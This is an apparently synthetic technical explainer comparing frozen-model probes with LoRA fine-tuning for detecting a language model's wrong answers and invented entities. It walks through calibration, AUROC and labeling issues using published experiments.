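# Detecting a language model's errors from its hidden states: frozen-base adapters compared with fine-tuning

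## Hidden states, probes, adapters and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can state a wrong date or sum as fluently as a correct one, so the wording alone is a poor guide to which answers are right. But the network computes millions of intermediate numbers as it writes, and experiments since 2022 have found that these contain some information about whether an answer is correct.

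Two families of methods try to extract that information. In one, researchers train a small component that reads the intermediate numbers and leaves the language model unchanged. In the other, they train the language model itself, using either all of its weights or a small added set, to give a usable estimate of its own correctness. The first approach takes little compute and cannot harm the model's other abilities. The second can adapt the model's computation to the task far more, which may produce a better detector but may also change what the model writes. Here, *base model* means the language model whose mistakes a detector has to catch. This includes chat models, although elsewhere in the field the term often means a model before any chat training.

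### From tokens to hidden states

The model first replaces every token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and returns another of the same length. Inside a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each vector that a layer returns is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the most recent token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

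In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A question and answer totaling 300 tokens therefore produce 9,600 hidden states, or about 39 million numbers, and any signal of error has to be among them.

In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state never depends on later ones. The hidden state at the last token of an answer can therefore draw on the whole question and answer, which makes it a natural place to read. Because later text cannot change earlier hidden states, the model can also store what attention needs from them (the "keys" and "values", each a hidden state multiplied by a weight matrix) and reuse it for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, accounts for much of the difference in compute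 between the ways of attaching a detector.

### The linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model stays unchanged. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write the linear kind as

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1: a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. On a hidden state of 4,096 numbers the probe has 4,096 weights and one b, so 4,097 parameters in all. Obeso and colleagues let p stand for the probability of an error. Other researchers train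 for the probability of a correct answer, and 1 − p converts one into the other.

Training requires a set of hidden states, each labeled by whether the answer was right or wrong. The loss for each example is −log p if the answer was wrong and −log(1 − p) if it was right. Training adjusts w and b to lower the total loss and leaves the base model, which produces h, unchanged.

A linear probe can use only information that lies along a single direction in the space of hidden states, while a deeper classifier can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Azaria and Mitchell used a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or about 1.09 million parameters for a 4,096-number input. A *read-only adapter* is any trained component, from the 4,097-parameter probe upwards, that reads a frozen model's internals without altering them. A larger adapter might learn more of the task by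 itself. Researchers check for this with control tasks, training the same probe on deliberately meaningless labels.

### LoRA, and two meanings of "frozen"

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of the model itself. In its full form it can change every weight, and the result is a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W₀ inside the model, which turns an input vector x into W₀x. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction:

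output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W₀. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the correction is also zero and the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

In practice, an adapter covers many matrices. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper about personalised models on phones, reports that a rank-16 LoRA on every projection of Qwen3-1.7B has 17.4 million parameters. That is about 1% of the model's 1.7 billion, but more than 4,000 times the probe's 4,097.

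LoRA changes a model's hidden states, although people often call the model frozen because W₀ never changes. Each adapted matrix adds BAx to its output, the next layer takes the altered vector as input, and the differences accumulate through the layers. A classifier on top of the adapted model therefore receives different vectors from those the original model would compute. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used this distinction to compare a probe, which had to work with the features already in the model, with LoRA detectors, which could change the features to suit the task. The difference in their scores measures what training through the model adds.

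Switching the LoRA off restores the original hidden states exactly. Whether it affects the answers therefore depends on when it is on.

### Four ways to attach a detector

| Arrangement | Do the answers change? | Extra computation per answer | What needs retraining when the base model is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only adapter | No | A small calculation on hidden states that the model computes anyway | The adapter, on hidden states from the new model |
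| LoRA in a second pass over the finished answer | No, since the LoRA is off while the model writes | A further pass over the question and answer | The LoRA matrices and any classifier on top |
| LoRA active while the model writes | They can | No further pass | The LoRA matrices and any classifier on top; the model's other abilities need a fresh check |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes, unless an untouched copy writes the answers | None if one model writes and scores; a second full model if a separate copy scores | All the weights, starting from the new model |

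Kapoor and colleagues used one set of weights to answer questions and another to score the answers in a second pass, and they named this as a drawback. A single model that did both would be simpler to run, but training would change its answers, so the correctness labels for its earlier answers would become outdated.

The second pass takes extra compute because an ordinary LoRA adapter can't reuse the base model's KV cache. A LoRA on the attention weights produces different keys and values from the base model's, so the whole text has to go through all the layers again (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025, *Activated LoRA*). Their method, developed at IBM, applies the adapted weights only to a short instruction placed after the answer and to whatever follows it. The question and answer keep the base model's hidden states, so the adapter can reuse the cache. They tested it on seven models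 of up to 14 billion parameters, with a 256-token answer and a 16-token verdict. The adapter's step ran at least 2 to 7 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA on 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts. One of their adapters rates certainty on a scale from 0 to 9, which stands for 5% to 95%. Its average error was 0.49 of a step, against 0.50 for ordinary LoRA, so it was no less accurate in that test. However, the test compared its ratings with another method's confidence estimates, not with whether the answers were correct.

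When the LoRA is active during writing, merging it into the base weights removes the extra computation. Hu and colleagues point out that adding BA into W₀ once lets the model run at its usual speed. Keeping the LoRA active during writing could, however, make the model's text worse.

Every arrangement needs further work when the language model is updated. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes retraining a linear probe on the new model as requiring few resources and usually being the best option, provided that the original labelled texts are still available. For error detection, however, having those texts may not be enough, because they are answers that the old model wrote and the new model may make different mistakes. If the labels record which questions the old model could answer, someone has to collect new labels for the new model.

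A probe may work less well after its model is trained further. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe for information in the model's context scored 0.864 on the original model and 0.714 after reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but its probes detect harmful prompts rather than errors.

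LoRA adapters trained before an update have a similar problem. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, simulated updates by training the underlying model further on four kinds of text, and reattached the adapter unchanged. At every stage, it did worse than it had on the original model, but still better than no adapter. They also estimated that retraining takes 4 hours per adapter on one A100 graphics processor, so a provider with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 processor hours per update. Retraining also requires the original data, and Wang and Antognini (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, note that a company hosting a client's adapter may have no right to keep the client's data. These adapters were trained for ordinary tasks such as classification, but a LoRA that detects errors depends on its base model in the same way. Both kinds of detector need to be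 rechecked or retrained after an update, but retraining the linear probe takes much less computation because it doesn't require backpropagation through the model.

### Where correctness labels come from

A *correctness label* marks one of the model's answers as right or wrong. Researchers usually create these labels by asking the model questions with known answers and checking its responses against those answers. A program can grade multiple-choice responses by checking the letter, but free text is harder to grade. Searching the response for the reference answer will reject "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and will accept a response that contains the right name among several wrong ones.

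Many researchers therefore have a second language model do the grading. Kapoor and colleagues tested automatic grading on answers from Llama 2 13B's chat version in five academic subjects, which some of them also graded by hand. The model's measured accuracy differed from its accuracy under human grading by an average of 16.8 percentage points with text search, 8.7 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.5 with GPT-4. These gaps probably understate the grading errors of all three methods, because wrongly passing one answer and wrongly failing another cancel out. The ranking also varied by subject, and in philosophy GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 2.3. A detector trained on labels from a model grader partly learns to predict the grader's verdicts, as well as whether answers are correct. Kapoor and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for speed and cost.

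A label can also describe a question instead of an answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them by string comparison. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know", so the detector learned to give a two-thirds probability that the model knew the answer. They credit Owain Evans with noticing a flaw in this method. If a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 picks at random, it will be right about three times in four, and the method will treat it as partly knowing the answer.

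Long responses mix true and false claims, so a single label for the whole response is of little use. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label individual names, dates and citations.

### AUROC, calibration error and KL divergence

The most common measure of a detector is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which some papers call AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a detector gives two correct answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

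AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector halved all four scores, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a user who read them as probabilities would be badly misled. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. If 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them (75%) are correct, while 40 have a confidence of 0.3 and 12 (30%) are correct, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

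A detector can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, a detector that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero. A detector that separates right from wrong answers but is poorly calibrated is easier to repair. Temperature scaling, which divides the sigmoid's input by a constant fitted on held-out examples, can improve calibration without changing the order of the scores. Kapoor and colleagues report ECE after this step and use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

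Neither measure registers what a detector has done to the base model. For that, researchers use *KL divergence*, which compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, P, with those of the changed model, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary

If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the changed model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the KL divergence is about 0.14 with natural logarithms. Identical models have a divergence of zero, so a read-only adapter always scores zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives a different value, about 0.13. Kapoor and colleagues used a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as a training penalty to keep the LoRA model close to the original. Obeso and colleagues tried KL divergence both as a penalty and as a measurement. KL divergence measures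 how far the probabilities have moved, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the answers became better or worse.

### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

Both families of methods go back to the early 2020s. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic worked with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first tried self-evaluation without any training. They showed the model an answer it had proposed, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true" as the score, which they named P(True). They then trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For this they added a value head, a small output layer that reads the hidden state at the last token, and trained the entire model along with it. P(IK) is therefore a case of full fine-tuning, even though its output layer resembles a probe.

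Trained only on trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.624 on grade-school mathematics problems and 0.606 on Lambada, a word-prediction test. Adding Lambada, arithmetic and programming tasks to the training data, but not the mathematics problems, raised the AUROC to 0.752 on the mathematics problems and 0.853 on Lambada. A footnote in the paper raises the possibility that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, and not whether it can answer the question itself. This doubt has persisted in the field. Researchers call information about whether a model can answer a question *privileged knowledge* if the model's own hidden states contain it and an outside observer cannot recover it.

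Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate network to read the model's hidden states and left the model itself unchanged. They argued that fine-tuning can damage a model's performance on other tasks. They used 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For five of the topics, they made the false statements mostly by swapping facts between rows of a table, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained their network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7B, using layer 20, and 83% on Llama 2 7B, using layer 16, where guessing would give 50%. The same network reached 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. This was an early *text-only baseline*, meaning a detector that receives the text without the base model's hidden states. It is a weak baseline because BERT has learned far fewer facts than OPT, and the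 gap in accuracy may reflect only that difference.

These statements came from tables and from ChatGPT, so the experiment tested whether hidden states reveal falsehood in text that the model reads. To test detection of the model's own mistakes, Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B write 245 sentences making factual claims, which three people checked by web search. The detector's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, with a best AUROC of 0.76. This was partly because the threshold was too low. The detector labelled about 70% of the sentences true, when slightly under half were. Increasing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.88, a value chosen on a held-out 30% of the sentences, raised the best layer's accuracy to 71%. When they asked GPT-4 which of the 245 sentences were true, it was right 84% of the time without access to OPT's hidden states.

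## A frozen probe and LoRA trained on the same graded answers

Kadavath and colleagues trained an entire model to predict its own correctness, while Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate network on top of an unchanged model. The two studies used different models, questions and labels, so comparing their scores reveals little about which approach detects errors better. Kapoor and colleagues published an early direct comparison in June 2024. They used the same graded answers to train a probe on a frozen model and two LoRA detectors.

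### The three detectors

Each detector takes a question and the model's answer and returns a probability that the answer is correct. The simplest, which Kapoor and colleagues call Probe, is a small feed-forward network that reads the last-layer hidden states of the frozen model. Their LoRA detector has the same design, but training also adjusts low-rank matrices inside the language model, which changes the hidden states the network reads.

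LoRA + Prompt adds a question after the proposed answer, asking whether that answer is correct, with "i" meaning no and "ii" meaning yes. It has no separate network; training adjusts the low-rank matrices until the model tends to pick the right option. The score is the probability of "ii" divided by the combined probability of "i" and "ii", so if the model gives "ii" a probability of 0.6 and "i" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Any gap between LoRA and LoRA + Prompt shows how much putting the task into words helps.

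Kapoor and colleagues trained detectors for six models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The LoRA matrices had rank 8. The training questions came from 16 existing datasets on subjects including school science, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and mathematics. They trained the detectors on about 20,000 graded answers and used 2,000 held-out answers for temperature scaling. A training run took one to three GPU-days.

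The tests used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the model picks the letter of one of the listed options. The open-ended form removes the options, so the model has to write its own answer, which GPT-3.5 Turbo then grades.

### Results on the two kinds of question

On multiple-choice questions, Probe had better calibration and AUROC than the methods that need no training. On open-ended questions it fell behind, and good performance required both LoRA and the worded question.

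The difference probably has to do with what the base model already computes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is a fair measure of confidence, and it improves as models get better. An open-ended answer has no comparable measure, because its probability depends on the wording as well as the content. The model has to spread its probability over every phrasing of the same idea. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to adding a synonym of one option to a multiple-choice question, which would lead a sensible model to split its probability between the two and make each look less certain. In their tests, the average token probability of an open-ended answer was a poor predictor of correctness and did not improve with better models. A probe has to find some other sign of correctness already present in the frozen hidden states, whereas LoRA can train the model to compute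 one.

Of the two other untrained methods, sampling ten answers and counting how many agree gave good calibration but separated right from wrong answers very weakly. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage separated them about as well as the weaker trained detectors did, but the percentages were still badly calibrated after temperature scaling.

Kapoor and colleagues plotted the three detectors' scores on MMLU but did not print the values. An earlier workshop paper, *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, March 2024), gives exact figures for an instruction-trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. A linear classifier on frozen last-layer features had a calibration error of 20.3%. Asking the model whether its answer was correct, with no training for that purpose, gave an error of 15.3%, and LoRA training on the same question reduced this to 12.1%. The frozen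 classifier did worse than the untrained prompt, although in the later paper Probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. The later paper's Probe was a deeper network, and its calibration error was measured after temperature scaling. Either change might account for the improvement.

The workshop paper also reports the accuracy of the yes-or-no verdicts, which rose from 53.0% with the untrained prompt to 64.0% with LoRA. The model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly, so a detector that always output "no" would have scored 50.7%. LoRA training therefore gave the verdicts a modest ability to separate right from wrong answers.

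Temperature scaling, a much simpler method that fits a single number to adjust the answer probabilities, came close to LoRA on calibration. Its error was 12.5% when Kapoor and colleagues fitted that number on MMLU's own training questions, but 31.0% when they fitted it on other datasets. The LoRA detector reached 12.1% without any MMLU training questions. This seems the stronger argument for LoRA, since users rarely have labels for exactly the questions they will ask.

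### The divergence penalty

Both LoRA detectors trained with the Jensen–Shannon penalty that keeps the adapted model's token probabilities close to the original's. It takes the average m of the two distributions p and q, and measures how far each lies from that average:

JSD(p‖q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

If the original model's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the changed model's are 0.75 and 0.25, m is 0.625 and 0.375, and the penalty is about 0.034. Kapoor and colleagues applied the penalty only at the answer tokens. They also tried ordinary KL divergence in each direction, but neither worked as well.

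Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It mainly changed how confident the detectors were, with little effect on how well they ranked answers. This is a little surprising, because the LoRA is off while the model writes its answers, so the penalty has no text to protect. A plausible explanation is that the penalty limits overfitting, since a model that has moved far from its starting point may have become overconfident in patterns from the training questions. Obeso and colleagues tried a KL penalty in live generation, where the LoRA can also change the text.

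### How many labels, and how far they carry

Grading answers costs money, particularly when only an expert can do it. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the training on smaller samples, down to 200 answers. About 1,000 answers were enough to beat the simpler baselines on open-ended questions and gave most of the benefit of 20,000. Performance kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 answers.

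They then trained detectors on one form of MMLU question, multiple choice or open-ended, and tested them on the other. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder. Probe did poorly in that direction, but LoRA + Prompt did almost as well as when it was trained on open-ended questions, and it even beat a Probe trained on them. This result favors LoRA more clearly than the scores from training and testing on the same format, because Probe had the advantage of training on the format being tested.

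LoRA + Prompt did about as well in the social sciences as in other fields, even though its training mixture contained almost nothing from them. On questions with no known answer, its confidence was lower than that of the untrained prompt. Its confidence also did not vary consistently with answer length, unlike raw token probabilities, which shrink as an answer gets longer.

Programming was a harder test because the training data included no code. Kapoor and colleagues gave three of the models 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and ran each solution against test cases. Mistral 7B's chat version solved 13 of them (21%). For its solutions, LoRA + Prompt raised AUROC from 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing, to 70.2%, though these figures are rough because so few solutions were correct. Calibration error rose from 52.7% to 56.1%, so the detector remained far too confident.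 Even so, a detector may rank unfamiliar answers usefully while its stated probabilities are badly off, so a fixed confidence threshold needs to be checked on the new task.

In the workshop paper, LoRA training on multiple-choice questions improved the calibration of Llama 2 13B's chat version on open-ended questions in 56 of the 57 subjects. But the verdicts remained inaccurate in some of those subjects, and Kapoor and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to more cautious probabilities. If a model is usually wrong, assigning low confidence to all its answers will lower the calibration error without distinguishing the right answers from the wrong ones.

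Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use such scores. They had 181 participants take a multiple-choice exam with suggested answers from the chat version of Mistral 7B, with about 20 people in each condition. Participants who saw scores from a trained detector agreed with the model more often when the scores were high, while those who saw random numbers largely ignored them. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability without any scores, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

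### What the detectors had learned

A detector could score well by judging whether a particular answer fits the question, or by learning that models often fail on certain kinds of question. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the second way with a person who speaks only English but has a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. When the friend speaks, this person can recognize the language, look up the error rate and make a decent guess about whether the friend has made a mistake, without understanding what was said.

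To separate the two, they retrained LoRA + Prompt after replacing the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones. They kept the correctness labels from the original answers, so the detector could learn only which questions tended to go with which label. Across three chat models, this detector performed surprisingly well, about as well as Probe, but much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. The full detector therefore uses the answer, and recognizing difficult questions accounts for only part of its success.

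Probe received the model's hidden states for the real question and answer, but scored no better than a detector trained on the question and a wrong answer. The two may rely on different information, but Probe's score alone is not evidence that the frozen hidden states contain any information beyond the difficulty of the question.

Results from sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate general-purpose model produces to summarize a text, support the same conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a small open model, and from OpenAI. On open-ended MMLU, both classifiers were competitive with Probe for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, although neither embedding model had access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. Training through the language model gave much better results than Probe or either embedding classifier.

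This seems to contradict Azaria and Mitchell, whose network did far better on OPT's hidden states than on BERT's vectors. The difference may lie in the data. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping facts within a topic, so knowing the topic was little help in predicting which statements were true. In MMLU, some subjects are much harder for a model than others, so any vector that encodes the subject will predict a good share of the errors. This makes a text-only baseline harder to beat on an exam that mixes subjects.

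Kapoor and colleagues also trained one model to judge another's answers. Mistral 7B achieved a higher AUROC on Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B did on its own answers. The researchers conclude that these detectors probably learn something that isn't specific to one model, so a single strong open model could estimate the reliability of many others, including closed models whose hidden states are unavailable. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues had linked good confidence estimates to self-knowledge.

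However, the experiment does not rule out privileged knowledge. Mistral 7B is the stronger model, so it may have learned more of the answers. Llama could have information about its own mistakes that Mistral lacks and still detect fewer of them. Later cross-model tests are meant to separate these two effects.

### Answering and judging with different weights

The detectors that did best in these tests share a practical weakness because they need the original weights to generate the answer and the LoRA-adapted weights to assess it. The workshop paper also tested using the adapted weights for both. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 49.3% to 47.0%, so the divergence penalty had not fully preserved the model's answers, and the detector's calibration error rose from 12.1% to 13.6%. The loss of accuracy is modest, but no improvement in calibration offsets it.

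Activated LoRA (Greenewald et al.) keeps the two sets of weights, but switching between them takes little compute because the adapter reuses the base model's cache for the question and answer. The attention computation needed before the verdict grows linearly with the text's length, rather than quadratically as in ordinary LoRA.

Because activated LoRA reuses the cache, it can't change how the model encodes the question and answer, only how later tokens attend to that encoding. Ordinary LoRA can change the encoding itself, so that the relevant information is easy to find when the model gives its verdict. Greenewald and colleagues think this difference is why activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank, although they used none above 32. On seven ordinary fine-tuning tasks with four models, the median difference in accuracy between the two methods was zero, though individual results varied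 widely in both directions.

In one respect, then, Activated LoRA resembles a read-only adapter: it takes the base model's hidden states for the answer as they are. Its certainty adapter is even closer to a probe, because a probe supplied its training targets. Greenewald and colleagues worked with IBM's Granite 3.2 8B and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected Granite's answers to questions from many datasets, with correctness labels.
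2. They asked the frozen model whether each answer was correct, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and saved the last-layer hidden state of the token it produced.
3. They trained a three-layer network to predict the correctness labels from those hidden states, and applied temperature scaling. Its calibration error on test data was 0.02.
4. They ran this probe over all the datasets and rounded its probabilities to the ten levels of the certainty scale.
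5. They trained the adapter to write the matching level when a short "certainty" marker follows an answer.

The correctness labels reached the adapter only through the probe, so its training did not reward it for catching errors that the probe had missed. This experiment therefore cannot show whether LoRA detects more than a probe does. The adapter is convenient because it writes its rating as ordinary text and a program can call it at any point in a conversation. Its speed advantage does not extend to the probe, which also leaves the model unchanged, can reuse the cached question and answer, and needs only a few extra tokens for the correctness question.

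### Linear probes on language-model judges

The IBM probe's calibration error of 0.02 suggests that frozen hidden states can support well-calibrated estimates. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, December 2025) tested this on a larger scale, using language models that act as judges. Given a question and two candidate responses, the judge writes out its reasoning and then says which response is better. Developers use these verdicts to train and rank other models, so they need to know which verdicts to trust.

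The probe is a linear regression on the hidden state of the judge's last token, trained to predict whether the verdict is right. It uses the layer that worked best on validation data. The loss is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If 80% of the verdicts in a group of similar cases are correct, predicting 0.8 for all of them gives the lowest expected loss, so training favors calibrated probabilities. The logarithmic loss that other probes use has the same property, so the choice of loss is unlikely to be the main reason for the results.

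They trained the probes on part of a collection called PPE, which holds about 23,000 comparisons, and tested them on the remainder. Roughly half of the comparisons test correctness, on questions in mathematics, science, coding and similar fields, and the others record human preferences. They also tested the probes, without retraining, on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The alternatives were to ask the judge for its confidence or to sample ten verdicts and measure agreement, which takes about ten times as much computation as the probe. These are the average calibration errors over six judges of 8 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families, three of them fine-tuned for judging:

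| Test data | Linear probe | Stated confidence | Majority of ten verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 4.2% | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| PPE, human preference | 6.6% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| JudgeBench | 8.5% | 16.2% | 19.0% |
| RewardBench | 12.9% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

The probe has the lowest average error on the first three and the highest on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easy, so the judges, which are usually overconfident, are right often enough to justify their confidence, while the probes' confidence is too low. They argue that erring toward low confidence is an advantage in fields such as medicine and law, where trusting a wrong verdict is harmful, and report that the verdicts the probe rated with high confidence were more often correct. But the RewardBench result also shows that the probe's probabilities depend on the difficulty of its training data.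 A user who applies it to easier or harder questions would have to recalibrate it.

They also tested two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The probe worked well on Llama Scout but less well on GPT-OSS-20B. On GPT-OSS-20B, its calibration error on the correctness data was 11.9%, compared with 9.8% for agreement between samples.

### Why the results differ

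Radharapu and colleagues compared their probes only with methods that need no training, so their results do not rule out a benefit from LoRA. Their measurements were also narrower than those of Kapoor and colleagues, whose case for LoRA rests on separating right from wrong answers as well as on calibration.

The tasks also differ. Choosing the better of two responses is closer to multiple choice, where Kapoor and colleagues' Probe did well, than to open-ended answering. The judge also writes out its reasoning and, at the researchers' request, states how sure it is before giving a verdict. The hidden state at the last token can reflect all of this text, including any hedging, whereas Kapoor and colleagues' Probe had only the question and a short answer.

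Details of the probes may matter as much. Kapoor and colleagues read the last layer, which feeds directly into the choice of the next token and may not be the best place to look for signs of error. Radharapu and colleagues chose the layer by validation, and Azaria and Mitchell had reported good results from layers 16 and 20 out of 32. Probe also lacked the worded question that helped LoRA + Prompt, whereas the IBM probe read the frozen model just after such a question. A probe with a well-chosen layer and the worded question would be a fairer comparison for LoRA + Prompt and might close some of the gap.

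The base models also differ. Kapoor and colleagues used models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from 2023, while the judges are newer and mostly larger. The judges' hidden states may contain a clearer signal of correctness, which would leave less for LoRA to add. The labels also differ in reliability, because Kapoor and colleagues graded open-ended answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes mistakes. A LoRA detector has more capacity than a small probe to learn GPT-3.5 Turbo's grading biases, and this could explain part of its lead on open-ended questions. The judges' correctness labels depend only on which of two responses the judge preferred, so they leave less room for this effect.

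## Detecting invented names and dates during generation

Kapoor and colleagues' detectors give one score to a short, finished answer. A long answer about a court case or a drug may contain dozens of names, dates and figures, and the reader needs to know which ones to doubt. Obeso and colleagues built detectors that score every token as the model writes it. They also measured how much their LoRA version changes the answer, since it stays on during writing.

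### Labels from a model with web search

The researchers chose to label entities: people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. Most fact-checking systems instead break a text into claims, but a claim is complete only when its sentence ends, and rewording the text into claims breaks the link to particular tokens. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, called a span, and a detector can judge it as soon as it appears. The drawback is that an error can lie in the relation between real things. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false although the academy and the year both exist. The annotator sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, but most spans were short, with a median of five tokens.

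The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual detail, and LongFact++, a set about ten times as large that Obeso and colleagues wrote. LongFact++ covers specialist topics, biographies, landmark US court cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet extracted the entities from each response, searched the web for them and marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as invented, so a true but obscure fact was labeled an error in the training data if the search could not confirm it. Annotation cost about $0.70 per response, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long responses used in training.

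The annotator's own mistakes were measured on 100 texts, which a language model produced by rewording Wikipedia passages and inserting 904 known errors. The annotator caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. All the errors it missed were in spans it never picked out. Training treats such errors as ordinary text, and the detection test excludes them, so the detection rates below apply only to errors that the annotator picked out.

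The false alarms may be the bigger problem. If one entity in ten were wrong, these rates would produce about 8 correct "invented" labels and 14 mistaken ones for every 100 entities. The real proportion of mistaken labels is probably lower, because the prompts were meant to draw out inventions, but facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than most, which could push it back up. A person who checked 50 randomly chosen labels agreed with 84% of them. When the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 responses, the detectors' AUROC rose by only about 0.01, so the choice between these two annotators matters little, though both could be making the same mistakes.

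### One probability per token

The linear probe applies the formula p = σ(w·h + b) from the first section to the hidden state of every token. It reads a layer 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and produces a score as each token is generated. The LoRA version adds low-rank matrices to all the layers before the probe and trains them along with w and b.

A label for a whole span is rather coarse. If a response has "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, only the last digits are actually at fault. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined a loss on tokens with a loss on spans:

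loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s)

BCE is the logarithmic loss from the first section. The first sum runs over all tokens. Each token takes the label of its span, and tokens outside any span count as supported. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, because ordinary text would otherwise dominate the loss. The second sum runs over spans and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

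Suppose an invented span has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so training pushes the first two scores up strongly even if nothing in those tokens is wrong. The span loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the span were supported, the span loss would be 2.30 and training would push the 0.9 down. The researchers raised ω from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each span. In testing, an entity's score is also its highest token score.

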